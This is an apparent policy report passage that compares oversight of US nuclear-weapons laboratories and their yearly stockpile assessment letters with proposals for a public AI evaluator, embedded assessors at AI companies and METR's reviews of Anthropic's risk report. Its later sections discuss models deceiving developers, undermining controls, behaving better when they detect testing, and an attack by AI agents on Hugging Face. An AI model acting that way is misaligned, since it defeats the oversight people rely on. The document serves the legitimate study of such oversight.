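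In May 2012, after inspectors general found that several agencies, including the General Services Administration, had overspent on their own conferences, the White House budget office told every agency to get high-level approval for any conference that would cost it more than $100,000. The limit applied to a department's total spending on an event, so if 100 scientists from different DOE laboratories each planned to spend $1,500 on the same physics meeting, none could go until a senior official in Washington had agreed.

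A request from a weapons laboratory now went through several more steps:

1. The laboratory gathered the names, costs and reasons for attending, and reviewed them itself.
2. It entered the request in a database for the whole department.
3. Headquarters reviewed the request, which took 49 days on average.
4. The head of NNSA approved it or cut the number of people. If the conference would cost $500,000 or more, the energy secretary had to sign a waiver.

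Livermore officials said the whole approval process for conferences could take nine months. Organizers often start inviting speakers three to six months ahead, so scientists could not safely promise to give a talk. Sandia looked at ten important conferences in 2013 and found 51 approvals that arrived less than 20 days before the event. While one Los Alamos request was pending, the airfare rose by $400, to $1,400.

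Los Alamos reported that its staff costs for conference oversight rose from $0.2 million a year to $1.6 million in fiscal 2013. It also spent $708,500 on software to track conference costs. These are small sums for a laboratory with a budget of more than $2 billion, and approval delays probably did more harm. Sandia sent about 45 people to a leading materials conference in 2011 and 23 in 2013. GAO could not say how much of the fall the approval process caused, because the government had also ordered agencies to cut travel spending by 30 percent and then cut budgets generally.

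The department later exempted well-known annual conferences from most of the paperwork. The rule had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the scientists it delayed worked for private contractors, but it still applied because the contractors were spending federal money. A publicly funded AI laboratory with a private operator would have the same problem.

### The case for close oversight

The Department of Energy had reasons to worry about its contractors. In 2004 much of Los Alamos shut down for seven months after a laser injured an intern and staff mistakenly reported that two classified disks were missing. In 2012 a nun and two other protesters broke into a protected area at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores uranium for weapons. In 2014 a waste drum that had been badly packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and leaked radiation. The repository closed for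 about three years, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication. Contractors' mistakes matter to the government because it owns these sites and pays for much of the damage.

GAO put the department's contract management on its first High Risk List in 1990. Contracts and large construction projects take about 90 percent of the department's budget, and GAO thought weak oversight exposed this money to fraud and waste. A program can leave the list if it improves on five criteria, which include leadership commitment and demonstrated progress. The Office of Science was removed in 2009. NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up contaminated sites, remained on the list, although GAO later narrowed the listing to their contracts and to projects costing more than $750 million.

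GAO kept both offices on the list in its February 2025 update but noted progress in the cleanup work (ExchangeMonitor, 2025). The department's oversight of contractors was still on the list in August 2026 (GAO, 2026).

The 2015 commission also viewed the Office of Science favorably, finding more trust between it and its laboratories than elsewhere. The Office of Science relies heavily on outside scientists to judge research, and it sends data requests to its ten laboratories through a single office. So it seems possible to have both lighter supervision and fewer failures. But the office's laboratories do less dangerous work than the weapons sites, which could explain much of the difference.

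The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was disappointed by parts of the commission's report. It argued that outside investigators had found waste and fraud that the department's local offices had missed, which is a good reason not to rely on local checks alone. But the group agreed with the commission on ending performance-based fees and using red teams, groups assigned to look for weaknesses, on new construction projects.

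The 2014 panel drew a different lesson from the accidents. Congress had asked it to consider new ways to govern the weapons laboratories and plants. The panel's co-chairs were Richard Mies, a retired admiral, and Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, which then ran Sandia. The 12 members read thousands of pages of earlier studies, visited sites, heard dozens of witnesses and compared NNSA with other organizations that do demanding technical work.

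Congress created NNSA in 2000 as a partly independent agency inside the department. Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) reported the panel's early conclusion that this experiment had failed, leaving two headquarters staffs with overlapping jobs. Augustine (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, told Congress that he saw similar problems behind the burst drum and the Y-12 break-in. In both cases, so many offices shared responsibility that it was hard to hold anyone accountable. If that is right, another layer of inspectors could make an accident more likely.

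The panel did find that one part of NNSA, Naval Reactors, worked very well. Naval Reactors develops the reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers and, like the weapons sites, does dangerous nuclear work under federal supervision. Its record suggests that the danger of the work does not fully explain the problems at the weapons sites.

### Los Alamos and Livermore under new contractors

After a series of management, safety and security problems at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy opened the contract to run the laboratory to competition for the first time. The University of California had been able to earn at most $8.7 million a year, and the department now offered up to $79 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005).

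The university kept a role in management by forming a consortium with the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. The consortium took over in June 2006 for an initial term of seven years, which could be extended to 20 for good performance (APS News, 2006). In 2007 the same four partners and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, took over Livermore. Sandia kept its existing contractor, which allows a comparison between two laboratories that changed contractors and one that did not. The fees in the table come from the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

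| Laboratory | Earlier contractor | Earlier yearly fee | Contractor after 2007 | Later yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California | Under $10 million | For-profit consortium | About $60 million |
| Livermore | University of California | Under $10 million | For-profit consortium | About $40 million |
| Sandia | Lockheed Martin | About $25 million | Lockheed Martin | About $25 million |

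The change brought other costs besides the fee. New Mexico taxed the new company at Los Alamos, although it had not taxed the university, and each laboratory's pension fund needed about $30 million from the government. Livermore's director thought the change had added $130 million to the laboratory's overhead, while the National Research Council committee estimated $70 million. These amounts are about 11 and 6 percent of the $1.15 billion the department gave Livermore for science and engineering in fiscal 2010. The government saved some money because it no longer paid into the university's pension plan, but the laboratory did not get the savings.

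Many scientists feared that managers would chase the fee at the expense of research. The committee asked for specific examples at all three laboratories and got none. Staff turnover was only 4 or 5 percent a year, apart from a round of layoffs at Livermore. Scientists did complain about time lost on paperwork, such as getting permission to work at home or take a laptop off the site. Sandia, where the contract had not changed, gave the committee a more useful comparison than any of the other reviews had. Many of the worst problems also existed there, so the committee concluded that the new contracts had not caused them.

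Typically no more than 10 percent of the performance fee depended on the quality of the science. The government mainly wanted better operations, but operations at Los Alamos did not improve. The consortium was in charge when the laboratory packed the waste drum that burst. In 2015 federal officials said they would not extend the contract because the consortium had missed its performance goals. The department later gave the cleanup of old nuclear waste to a separate contractor.

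In June 2018, NNSA awarded the contract to manage Los Alamos to Triad, a team led by Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University (NNSA 2018). ExchangeMonitor's *Returning Los Alamos to Non-Profit Mindset Key to Big Triad Win* (2018) reports that a University of California executive said removing the profit-seeking mindset had been key to the win. But the fees did not return to their earlier level. Shortly before the award, ExchangeMonitor reported that the winner could earn up to $50 million a year.

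A fee about seven times as high therefore brought no obvious improvement in safety at Los Alamos. The university also had serious failures when it ran the laboratory alone, so the record doesn't show that profit made Los Alamos less safe. Livermore's consortium had nearly the same owners and the same kind of contract, and it was still in place in 2019. The government changed the contractor at Los Alamos after a run of serious problems, when some improvement was likely whoever took over. That makes the lack of a clear improvement more disappointing, but the evidence comes from only one laboratory.

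### Which recommendations the government carried out

Galvin's task force wanted to take most of the laboratories out of the federal system. One or more nonprofit corporations would run them under trustees appointed by the president, and the Department of Energy would become their customer. The task force explained in its Secretary of Energy Advisory Board report that "world-class commercial customers do not tell their suppliers how to do things." Members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories. The task force expected the change to make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective.

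The comparison with commercial customers is imperfect because a company can usually replace a supplier it dislikes and is not responsible for cleaning up the supplier's radioactive waste. The task force accepted that the government would have to keep some of the liability for past nuclear work. Members of Congress introduced bills to reorganize the laboratories, but the proposal had to compete with what Issues in Science and Technology called a "mountain of incompatible recommendations." The government still owns the laboratories and hires contractors to run them.

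The Augustine-Mies panel made 19 recommendations. It wanted the president and Congress to pay more attention to nuclear weapons, which Mies (2016) called "orphans" of both branches, and clearer lines of authority inside the department. Fifteen months later Augustine reported better coordination but the same basic problems. A follow-up panel tracked the reforms for more than four years. When the panel published its final report, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), NNSA had issued new directives on governing its sites and had carried out a peer review at each one. Relations with the contractors still needed attention, and the panel made 16 more proposals.

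The 2015 commission made 36 recommendations. Two of them concerned how much freedom a laboratory should have:

- The department and each laboratory should agree on a yearly plan of less than ten pages, and the laboratory should then be free to carry it out.
- Laboratories should follow ordinary federal, state and industry standards for work that is not nuclear, highly hazardous or secret.

The commission also wanted to replace performance-based fees with fixed ones. It thought grading contractors every year encouraged them to tick boxes and made them look interested only in profit. At the weapons laboratories, the available fees ranged from 1.6 percent of the department's funding at Sandia to 3.8 percent at Livermore. The average for all the laboratories was about 1.8 percent.

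Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz published a formal response in February 2016. *Moniz lays out steps to fix 'broken' relationship with labs* (Marshall, 2016) described it as a sweeping plan to repair the department's relationship with the laboratories. Moniz had already revived a council of laboratory directors and a board on laboratory operations. But Argonne's contractor still earned a graded fee for 2025, ten years after the commission advised against such fees.

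In 2022 a group of six NNSA employees again recommended ending award fees for the agency's prime contractors. Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors; M&O Parent Cos. of Little Help* reports that they saw no "lasting benefit" from the contractors' parent companies. They also thought the fees made laboratory leaders and corporate boards too eager for high scores, according to ExchangeMonitor. Ending the fees was first on the list of recommendations that Tilden (2023) presented in February 2023, when NNSA was still working out how to act on them.

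The department has been slow to carry out GAO's recommendations as well. In June 2024, GAO listed 27 that the department should treat as priorities. By the following spring, the department had carried out three, and GAO (2025) had added seven and dropped one, bringing the total to 30.

The department has mostly adopted reforms that it could make on its own without giving up much control, such as councils, directives and peer reviews. Proposals to change who owns the laboratories or how contractors earn their fees have had much less success. A new institution would do better to get these terms right in its first contract than to rely on a later commission to fix them.

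### Why agreement among experts proves less than it seems

The reviews agree partly because some of the same people wrote them. Augustine and T. J. Glauthier both served on the 2014 panel, which Augustine co-chaired, and on the 2015 commission, which Glauthier co-chaired. Michael Anastasio, another member of the 2014 panel, had directed Livermore and led the University of California's bid for Los Alamos. The later groups also read and cited the earlier reports.

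Much of their evidence came from people who worked for the laboratories or the department and had reason to blame the other side. The Galvin task force based its estimate of savings largely on laboratory staff's guesses, which ranged from 10 to 50 percent, and on its members' knowledge of private industry. Weida and Markusen (1995) objected in *An Alternative To The Galvin Report* that the task force had excluded ordinary citizens who wanted to contribute. People who live near a nuclear site might well want more inspections than its managers do.

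A more basic difficulty is that a panel can count inspections but can't estimate how many accidents they prevented without similar, less supervised laboratories for comparison. The 2015 commission did compare the contractor-run laboratories with the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory, and found the government laboratory's research less consistently good. But only about 10 percent of that laboratory's money pays for its own research, and the rest goes elsewhere or pays for managing programs, so its weaker record may have little to do with who employs the scientists.

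By 2015 the laboratories had set up their own systems for checking safety and finances, and the commission reported that this had allowed some of the department's site offices to halve their staff. Comparing accidents and costs between those sites and sites that kept more inspectors would be a better test than another round of interviews.

### Contract terms for an institution that must react within weeks

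An AI evaluator may get a new model only a few weeks before its release. If the evaluator had to wait 49 days for headquarters to approve a request, or three to six months to move money between programs, the public would be using the model before the tests began.

The most important term is therefore the freedom to start new work without asking. The commission's short yearly plan is a good model. The sponsor and the evaluator would agree on goals and a budget once a year, and the evaluator could do any work within those limits without further approval. The plan could require the evaluator to test whether new models help with chemical weapons, for example, but it should not list the models, because some will not exist yet when officials write the plan.

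The evaluator would need similar freedom with money. If its computing needs suddenly doubled, it should be able to move money from another project and tell its sponsor afterwards. A contract alone cannot guarantee this, because Congress sets the main limits on moving funds. The evaluator's supporters would have to ask Congress for one or two broad budget lines at the start and resist adding another for each new danger.

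Strict rules make sense for security, because an evaluator would hold companies' secrets and perhaps classified information about weapons. But Los Alamos lost months of work over disks that were wrongly thought to be missing. The sponsor should settle the security rules in advance so that each new model does not need its own negotiation. Ordinary commercial standards should be enough for travel and office purchases. Where an official still has to approve something, the contract could name that person and set a deadline. GAO recommended time frames for conference decisions, and a contract could go further by treating a missed deadline as approval.

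The type of fee probably matters less. A fixed fee would suit an evaluator better than a performance fee, because a yearly scorecard rewards tasks that officials could foresee a year earlier. NASA switched its Jet Propulsion Laboratory to a fixed fee around 2009, and people there told the commission that the change had reduced bureaucracy. They may be biased, but Los Alamos's experience gives little reason to think a large performance fee would have worked better.

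In exchange for this freedom, the evaluator would have to show its sponsor results and problems as they came up. The laboratories lost some of their independence because they withheld information from the department. The sponsor would also need staff able to judge the tests, or it would have little choice but to go back to checking paperwork.

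## A working procedure: the weapons laboratory directors' yearly stockpile assessments

On September 22, 2025, Sandia director Laura McGill signed her first annual letter to the energy secretary about the condition of the country's nuclear weapons, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'*. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore also write letters each year, as does the commander of US Strategic Command, the part of the military that plans for the weapons' use. The letters then go to the president and Congress, and nobody may change them on the way.

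A public AI evaluator will sometimes have to report findings the government does not want to hear. The weapons laboratories have had a procedure for this since the 1990s. It specifies who must report and by what date, and it is required by law.

President Clinton ordered the first assessments in August 1995, when he announced that the United States would negotiate a treaty to ban nuclear tests. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles 2020) explains that Clinton reserved the right to leave the treaty if the government lost confidence in an essential weapon. The president therefore needed a yearly judgment, made without nuclear tests, of whether the weapons still worked. The assessments continued after the Senate rejected the treaty, and Congress wrote them into law in 2002. The law is now section 6117 of title 10 of the US Code (formerly section 2525 of title 50).

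### From a dismantled warhead to the president

The law requires each official to assess the weapon types for which that official is directly responsible. The United States has seven types. Los Alamos is responsible for four (the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads), Livermore for the other three, and Sandia for the non-nuclear parts of all seven. The laboratory directors assess safety, reliability and performance. The commander also assesses whether the weapons would do their military job.

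Most of the evidence comes from taking weapons apart. Every year, engineers at the Pantex plant in Texas inspect the components of at least one weapon of each type and test samples of its materials. Sandia has a machine that spins, shakes and shocks a part simultaneously, because hardware reacts differently when these stresses are combined. The military also flies mock weapons. If a test result is unusual, the laboratory investigates the cause and whether other weapons have the same fault.

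Los Alamos and Livermore then compare margins with uncertainties, a method that GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes. The margin is the distance between a critical quantity and the point at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty is how far off the laboratory's estimate of that distance could be. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first stage of a warhead must release 100 units of energy to set off the second stage, and computer models predict 130. The margin is 30 units, and if the prediction could be off by 10, the laboratory can be confident. Now suppose that aging has cut the predicted energy to 115, and that scientists could be wrong by 20 units about how the older material behaves. The margin is now 15 units, which is smaller than the uncertainty, so the director has a concern to report.

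Shalles, who wrote for Los Alamos, gives the laboratory's calendar for turning this evidence into a letter:

1. In January NNSA sends the director instructions and a schedule.
2. In February the director appoints a red team of weapons experts from all three laboratories.
3. From March to July the managers of each weapon circulate three drafts of a technical report. Colleagues read the first draft. The other laboratories, NNSA and military officers read the next, and the laboratory's deputy directors read the last.
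4. From April to August four teams from Livermore, one for each Los Alamos weapon, present their own findings to the Los Alamos staff and then to the director.
5. In August the red team gives the director its written report.
6. By September 30 the director signs the letter.
7. By December 1 the commander of Strategic Command signs a separate letter, after taking advice from a group of retired weapons experts.
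8. By February 1 the secretaries of energy and defense send all the letters to the president. They may add comments but must pass on the letters without change.
9. By March 15 the president sends the letters to Congress. If the president misses that date, the directors and the commander must brief the defense committees themselves by March 30.

The last of these rules closes an obvious gap. Without it, a president who disliked a letter could simply keep it.

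In each letter, the director must state whether the country needs to explode a nuclear weapon underground to settle some doubt. If so, the director must name the test and explain why nothing else would do. The director must also list any tests that would be useful but not necessary. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the letter to cover the quality of the laboratory's scientific tools, the red team's findings and any open investigations. Directors and the commander must also report anything that made it harder to judge the weapons accurately.

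Los Alamos National Laboratory says the work behind its letter takes nearly 14 months, so each round starts before the previous one has reached Congress. More than 1,000 staff contribute, and the technical assessment is about 100 pages long. Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, recalls that several of the early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long. Directors gradually added material on computer models, aging and programs to extend the weapons' lives, and the law now requires the president and Congress to receive everything in classified form.

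Not all of the 1,000 people work on the letter itself. According to Shalles, the yearly reports summarize what the stewardship program learns in its regular work, and nobody does calculations or experiments specially for them. The laboratory also relies on an archive of tens of millions of records, including the results of past nuclear tests. A new institution could copy the letter within a year, but it would not have comparable research or records to base it on.

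### How well the checks work

GAO examined the 2005 and 2006 rounds. Its staff read the main reports and interviewed officials at the laboratories, in the military and in Congress. A House subcommittee had asked GAO to describe the procedure, and GAO did not check whether the assessments were correct.

Laboratory officials told GAO that the red teams could go where they liked and interview employees without warning management. Some members had retired from the laboratories, which made it easier for them to be blunt. But the red teams had no budgets and could not run experiments or gather data, so they could only question the people who had done the work. At Los Alamos, the red team's findings went to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff.

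Congress dealt with part of this in the defense act for fiscal 2010, which allowed NNSA to set up teams to assess a weapon from the design laboratory that isn't responsible for it. These include the Livermore teams that assess Los Alamos's warheads. The law gives the teams access to all inspection and nuclear test data on every weapon and requires them to do their own calculations and experiments, which makes them a much stronger check than a red team. But while the law requires red teams, it only permits these teams, so NNSA could stop using them without asking Congress.

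The timing also weakens these reviews. Livermore's teams brief the Los Alamos director in August but deliver their written reports in December, more than two months after the director has signed. The president and Congress automatically receive the director's summary of the reviewers' reports, but not the reports themselves. Nothing in the law would stop a director from softening the reviewers' conclusions, although the secretaries are not allowed to soften the director's letter. Attaching the reviewers' own summaries would be a simple improvement.

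GAO also found that Pantex had fallen behind on inspections. NNSA officials said this affected how complete the laboratories' assessments could be. Directors are independent and the law protects their letters, but they still cannot say much about a weapon unless someone has taken it apart and inspected it.

The letters contain disagreements. In the 2005 round, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether the laboratories' scientific tools were good enough. The directors and the commander of Strategic Command differed over whether the country would need nuclear tests in the long term. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, pointed out both disagreements in a summary for the president. NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth the five months it took to write, but congressional staff found it useful for comparing one year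 with the next.

No nuclear test has ever confirmed or contradicted the directors' assessments, because the last American test was in 1992, before the assessments began. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. Since testing ended, the laboratories have had to rely far more on experts reviewing one another. Inspectors can still find a cracked component, but without a test nobody can check whether the directors' overall judgment is right.

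### Whether the directors are independent

Los Alamos designed all four weapons that its director assesses, and it gets most of its money from the program that maintains them. An accountant with similar ties to a company would not be allowed to audit it.

It is less clear which way these interests push the directors. Saying that all is well supports the claim that stewardship works, and that claim justifies the program, but reporting a problem can bring in money to study and fix it. In its yearly instructions, NNSA tells the laboratories not to use the technical reports to argue for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, which suggests that officials have worried about exaggerated needs as well as hidden faults. The directors have more freedom in their own letters, and Sandia's includes news of its modernization programs.

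Directors may therefore be most tempted to err by writing a letter that says the weapons are reliable and the laboratory needs better equipment. Both claims could well be true, but a director would also make them to protect the budget, and an outsider who cannot read the classified evidence cannot tell whether it supports them.

The main protection against this is rivalry. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed intensely to design each new weapon, with Sandia working on both teams. A Livermore physicist who finds a mistake in a Los Alamos warhead has the expertise to prove it and no reason to be embarrassed by it. But the two laboratories share a sponsor and a program, and each reviews the other, so if Livermore's teams were harsh one year, they could expect the same treatment the next. Both laboratories might also keep quiet about a weakness in the computer models they depend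 on.

The rivalry may also have weakened, because the laboratories have held no full-scale design competitions since testing stopped. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015) reports that, according to the National Academies, this had kept designers from using all their skills. The Academies wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to compete again, up to the point of building prototypes. If that diagnosis is right, reviewers need to build the kind of thing they review, at least occasionally, and an AI evaluator that had never trained a model would have the same weakness.

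Strategic Command provides a different kind of check, because its commander has to rely on the weapons and does not run a laboratory. But many of the commander's expert advisers used to work at the laboratories, because few people understand thermonuclear weapons and most of them learned the subject in the same few places.

Signing the letter probably makes a director ask harder questions in August, since a named person will have to explain any failure. McGill spoke of "a weight that comes with this responsibility," and Wallace (2018), in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, called the letter one of the most important parts of a Los Alamos director's job. But these are the directors' own accounts, and nobody has compared signed assessments with unsigned ones. The law that protects the letter also gives the director no job protection, and the Department of Energy can replace the contractor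 that employs the director.

The system seems better at protecting a technical judgment from political interference than at making sure the judgment is independent. The rule against changes keeps politicians from altering it, but Congress left it optional to use outside teams to check for the laboratory's own bias.

### A letter about an AI model

Suppose that Congress gave the director of a public AI evaluator a similar duty. In May the director signs a letter about Model K, an imaginary frontier model that a company already uses internally and plans to release in June. Following the law on nuclear weapons, the director reports that:

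- Model K would give little help to an untrained person trying to make a nerve agent. The director is confident about this.
- Model K probably does not hide its mistakes from its developers, but the available tests could miss a careful attempt.
- The evaluator needs one more experiment before release, on a version of Model K without safeguards. The company's own results are no substitute because they come from an earlier version.
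- The red team thinks the director is too confident about hidden mistakes, and explains why in an appendix.
- Two investigations into strange behavior during training are still open.
- The company refused to share records of how its own staff use Model K, so the director does not know how often it misbehaves there.

Admitting that records are missing would be the easiest part to arrange. An evaluator could adopt the rule today without a new law, and it would discourage companies from withholding records, since their refusals would be reported to the president.

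The signature is harder to adapt. The director of Los Alamos signs for weapons that the laboratory designed and has studied for decades. The director of a public evaluator would be signing for another organization's product after a few weeks of tests, and could honestly vouch only for the tests. Requiring two letters, as the weapons law does, would make more sense. The head of the company would sign one about the model as a whole and the evaluator would sign one about its findings, so Congress could compare them.

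The red team would need people who understand frontier models but do not answer to either the company or the evaluator. The closest match to Livermore would be a rival AI company, whose engineers would know where to look for problems. But they would also learn their competitor's secrets, whereas the weapons laboratories can share secrets because they all work for one government. A second public body is more realistic. For example, UK AISI could review CAISI's assessments of some models, and CAISI could review UK AISI's. Both would need their own access to the model and enough computing power to run new experiments. Otherwise the reviewers could only ask questions, as GAO found with the weapons red teams.

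Access would also need a law, or at least a contract that the company could not easily cancel. Livermore's teams do not have to persuade Los Alamos to give them test data. For Model K, the equivalent data would be training records, internal test results, logs of use inside the company and versions of the model from different stages of training, all of which a frontier company owns.

Only Congress could give an AI evaluator the same rule against changing its director's letter. The director could promise to be frank, and a friendly secretary could promise to forward whatever the director wrote, but neither promise would bind their successors. CAISI has no such law, and it has stopped publishing reports.

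### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to give outsiders internal access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access much like an employee's. The team's six members, known as embedded assessors, have company laptops and desks and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

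Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes, but it can require the team to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes these terms in Ukrainian translation.

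OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, which have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls, and check whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.
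- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The other three are closer to independent reviewers, although none has the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

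The table sets some of these arrangements beside Livermore's reviews of Los Alamos.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewed institution can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore teams at Los Alamos | All inspection and nuclear test data | The Los Alamos director summarizes them in the letter |
| METR team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Require removals in preset categories, but not block publication |
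| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Request removal of non-public information. Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The nonprofit Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least a few people with authority over the company will read about the internal models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce is taking no payment, that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get.

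The sharpest contrast with the weapons laboratories is in whom assessors can talk to. A red team at Los Alamos can question any employee without telling management. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages, and said that employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

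Von Arx is probably right about what matters most here. A company can prepare its documents for an inspection, but an engineer may still mention over lunch that a monitor has been broken for weeks. If the reviewer needs permission to follow that up, asking for it tells management where to look.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and METR reviewed in October is the nearest thing in AI to a laboratory's yearly assessment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend), models that automate AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misalignment into numbered claims and lists ways the case could be wrong. It also includes a review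 by Anthropic's own model, Claude, as a kind of self-assessment.

METR reviewed the misalignment section under older and weaker terms than the embedded team had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of their review or block it altogether.

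They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples in the unpublished internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

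Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but it was free to decide otherwise, so one good decision offers little protection. The weapons law requires officials to forward the letter even in a year when they would rather not.

METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5 and covering the automation of AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. In a weapons scientist's terms, the margin was smaller than the uncertainty. METR had also faulted Anthropic's previous report, for February 2026, because it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

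METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which counts against the idea that its closeness to the company has silenced it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) still answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants.

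The weapons laboratories would also fail the accountants' test, because their reviewers are former colleagues and regular rivals. The government accepts this because nobody else knows enough to review the work, and the same is probably true of frontier AI for now. Gyges's point about authority is much stronger. Los Alamos cannot dismiss its red team, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and OpenAI's pilots will expire within months. Proposals in Congress to place government evaluators inside AI companies are one possible answer.

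The AI arrangements are more public, though. Anyone can read METR's criticisms of Anthropic, while the public learns nothing about the state of the nuclear weapons except that a director is "absolutely confident."

### Where the comparison breaks down

The government takes 14 months to assess seven types of weapon, all decades old. AI companies replace their best models within months. Anthropic's August report covered its models as they stood on July 15, and METR's reviews of the report came out 14 and 16 weeks later. A 14-month assessment of Model K would reach Congress after the company had replaced the model.

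An evaluator could get around this by splitting the work. Once a year it could examine what changes slowly, such as how a company trains its models, monitors them and responds to trouble. For each new model it would then write a few pages on what had changed. This would also deal with a problem that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises. Evaluators have often tested only the finished model shortly before release, but a model can do harm while the company is still developing it. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than such tests would cover.

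The yearly letters are also a poor way to report emergencies. Officials told GAO that if a weapon suddenly needed a nuclear test, they would tell the president and Congress immediately rather than wait for the next letter. Sudden problems are likely to be more common with AI, so an evaluator would need a separate right to report urgent problems without permission from the company or its own department.

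Another difficulty is that nobody has written an agreed specification for how safe a frontier model should be. Before a warhead enters service, the laboratory certifies that it meets written military requirements, including the explosive power it must produce and the heat, cold and vibration it must survive. In the yearly assessment, the director judges only whether the weapon still meets those requirements. The director who signed the letter on Model K would have to decide how much help with a nerve agent counts as "little," and a company that disliked the answer could reasonably ask who had set the standard. Congress or a regulator would have to set one first. Otherwise, the director could report what the laboratory observed but would have no agreed basis for saying whether the model was safe enough.

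Unlike a warhead, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The reviewers therefore need records of real use, which are among the things companies are most reluctant to share.

Secrecy would also have to work differently. Very few people need to know whether a W76 would explode, and publishing its faults would help an enemy. Millions of people may use Model K, and hospitals or banks choosing a model would want to know what the evaluator had found. But a detailed account of how testers got around its safeguards would help criminals. The evaluator would need to write a full report for the government and a shorter one for the public, with a statement from the red team that the shorter one is not misleading. METR already does something similar by telling readers whether removed information affected its conclusions.

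State ownership may be the hardest feature to replace. The government owns the weapons, the laboratories and the test data, so it can order Los Alamos to open its files to Livermore, but it does not own frontier models. Federal agencies might partly make up for this by refusing to use any model without a signed letter, though a company that cared little about federal contracts could ignore the demand.

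An AI evaluator's predictions would be easier to check than the weapons laboratories' assessments. The laboratory directors have been signing their letters since the 1990s without a nuclear explosion to check them against. If the evaluator wrote in May that Model K would rarely deceive its users, it could check that claim against millions of conversations by August. Congress could use a yearly list of which predictions had held up to judge how far to trust the evaluator's director.

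## Workforce data: public laboratories competing with industry for technical staff

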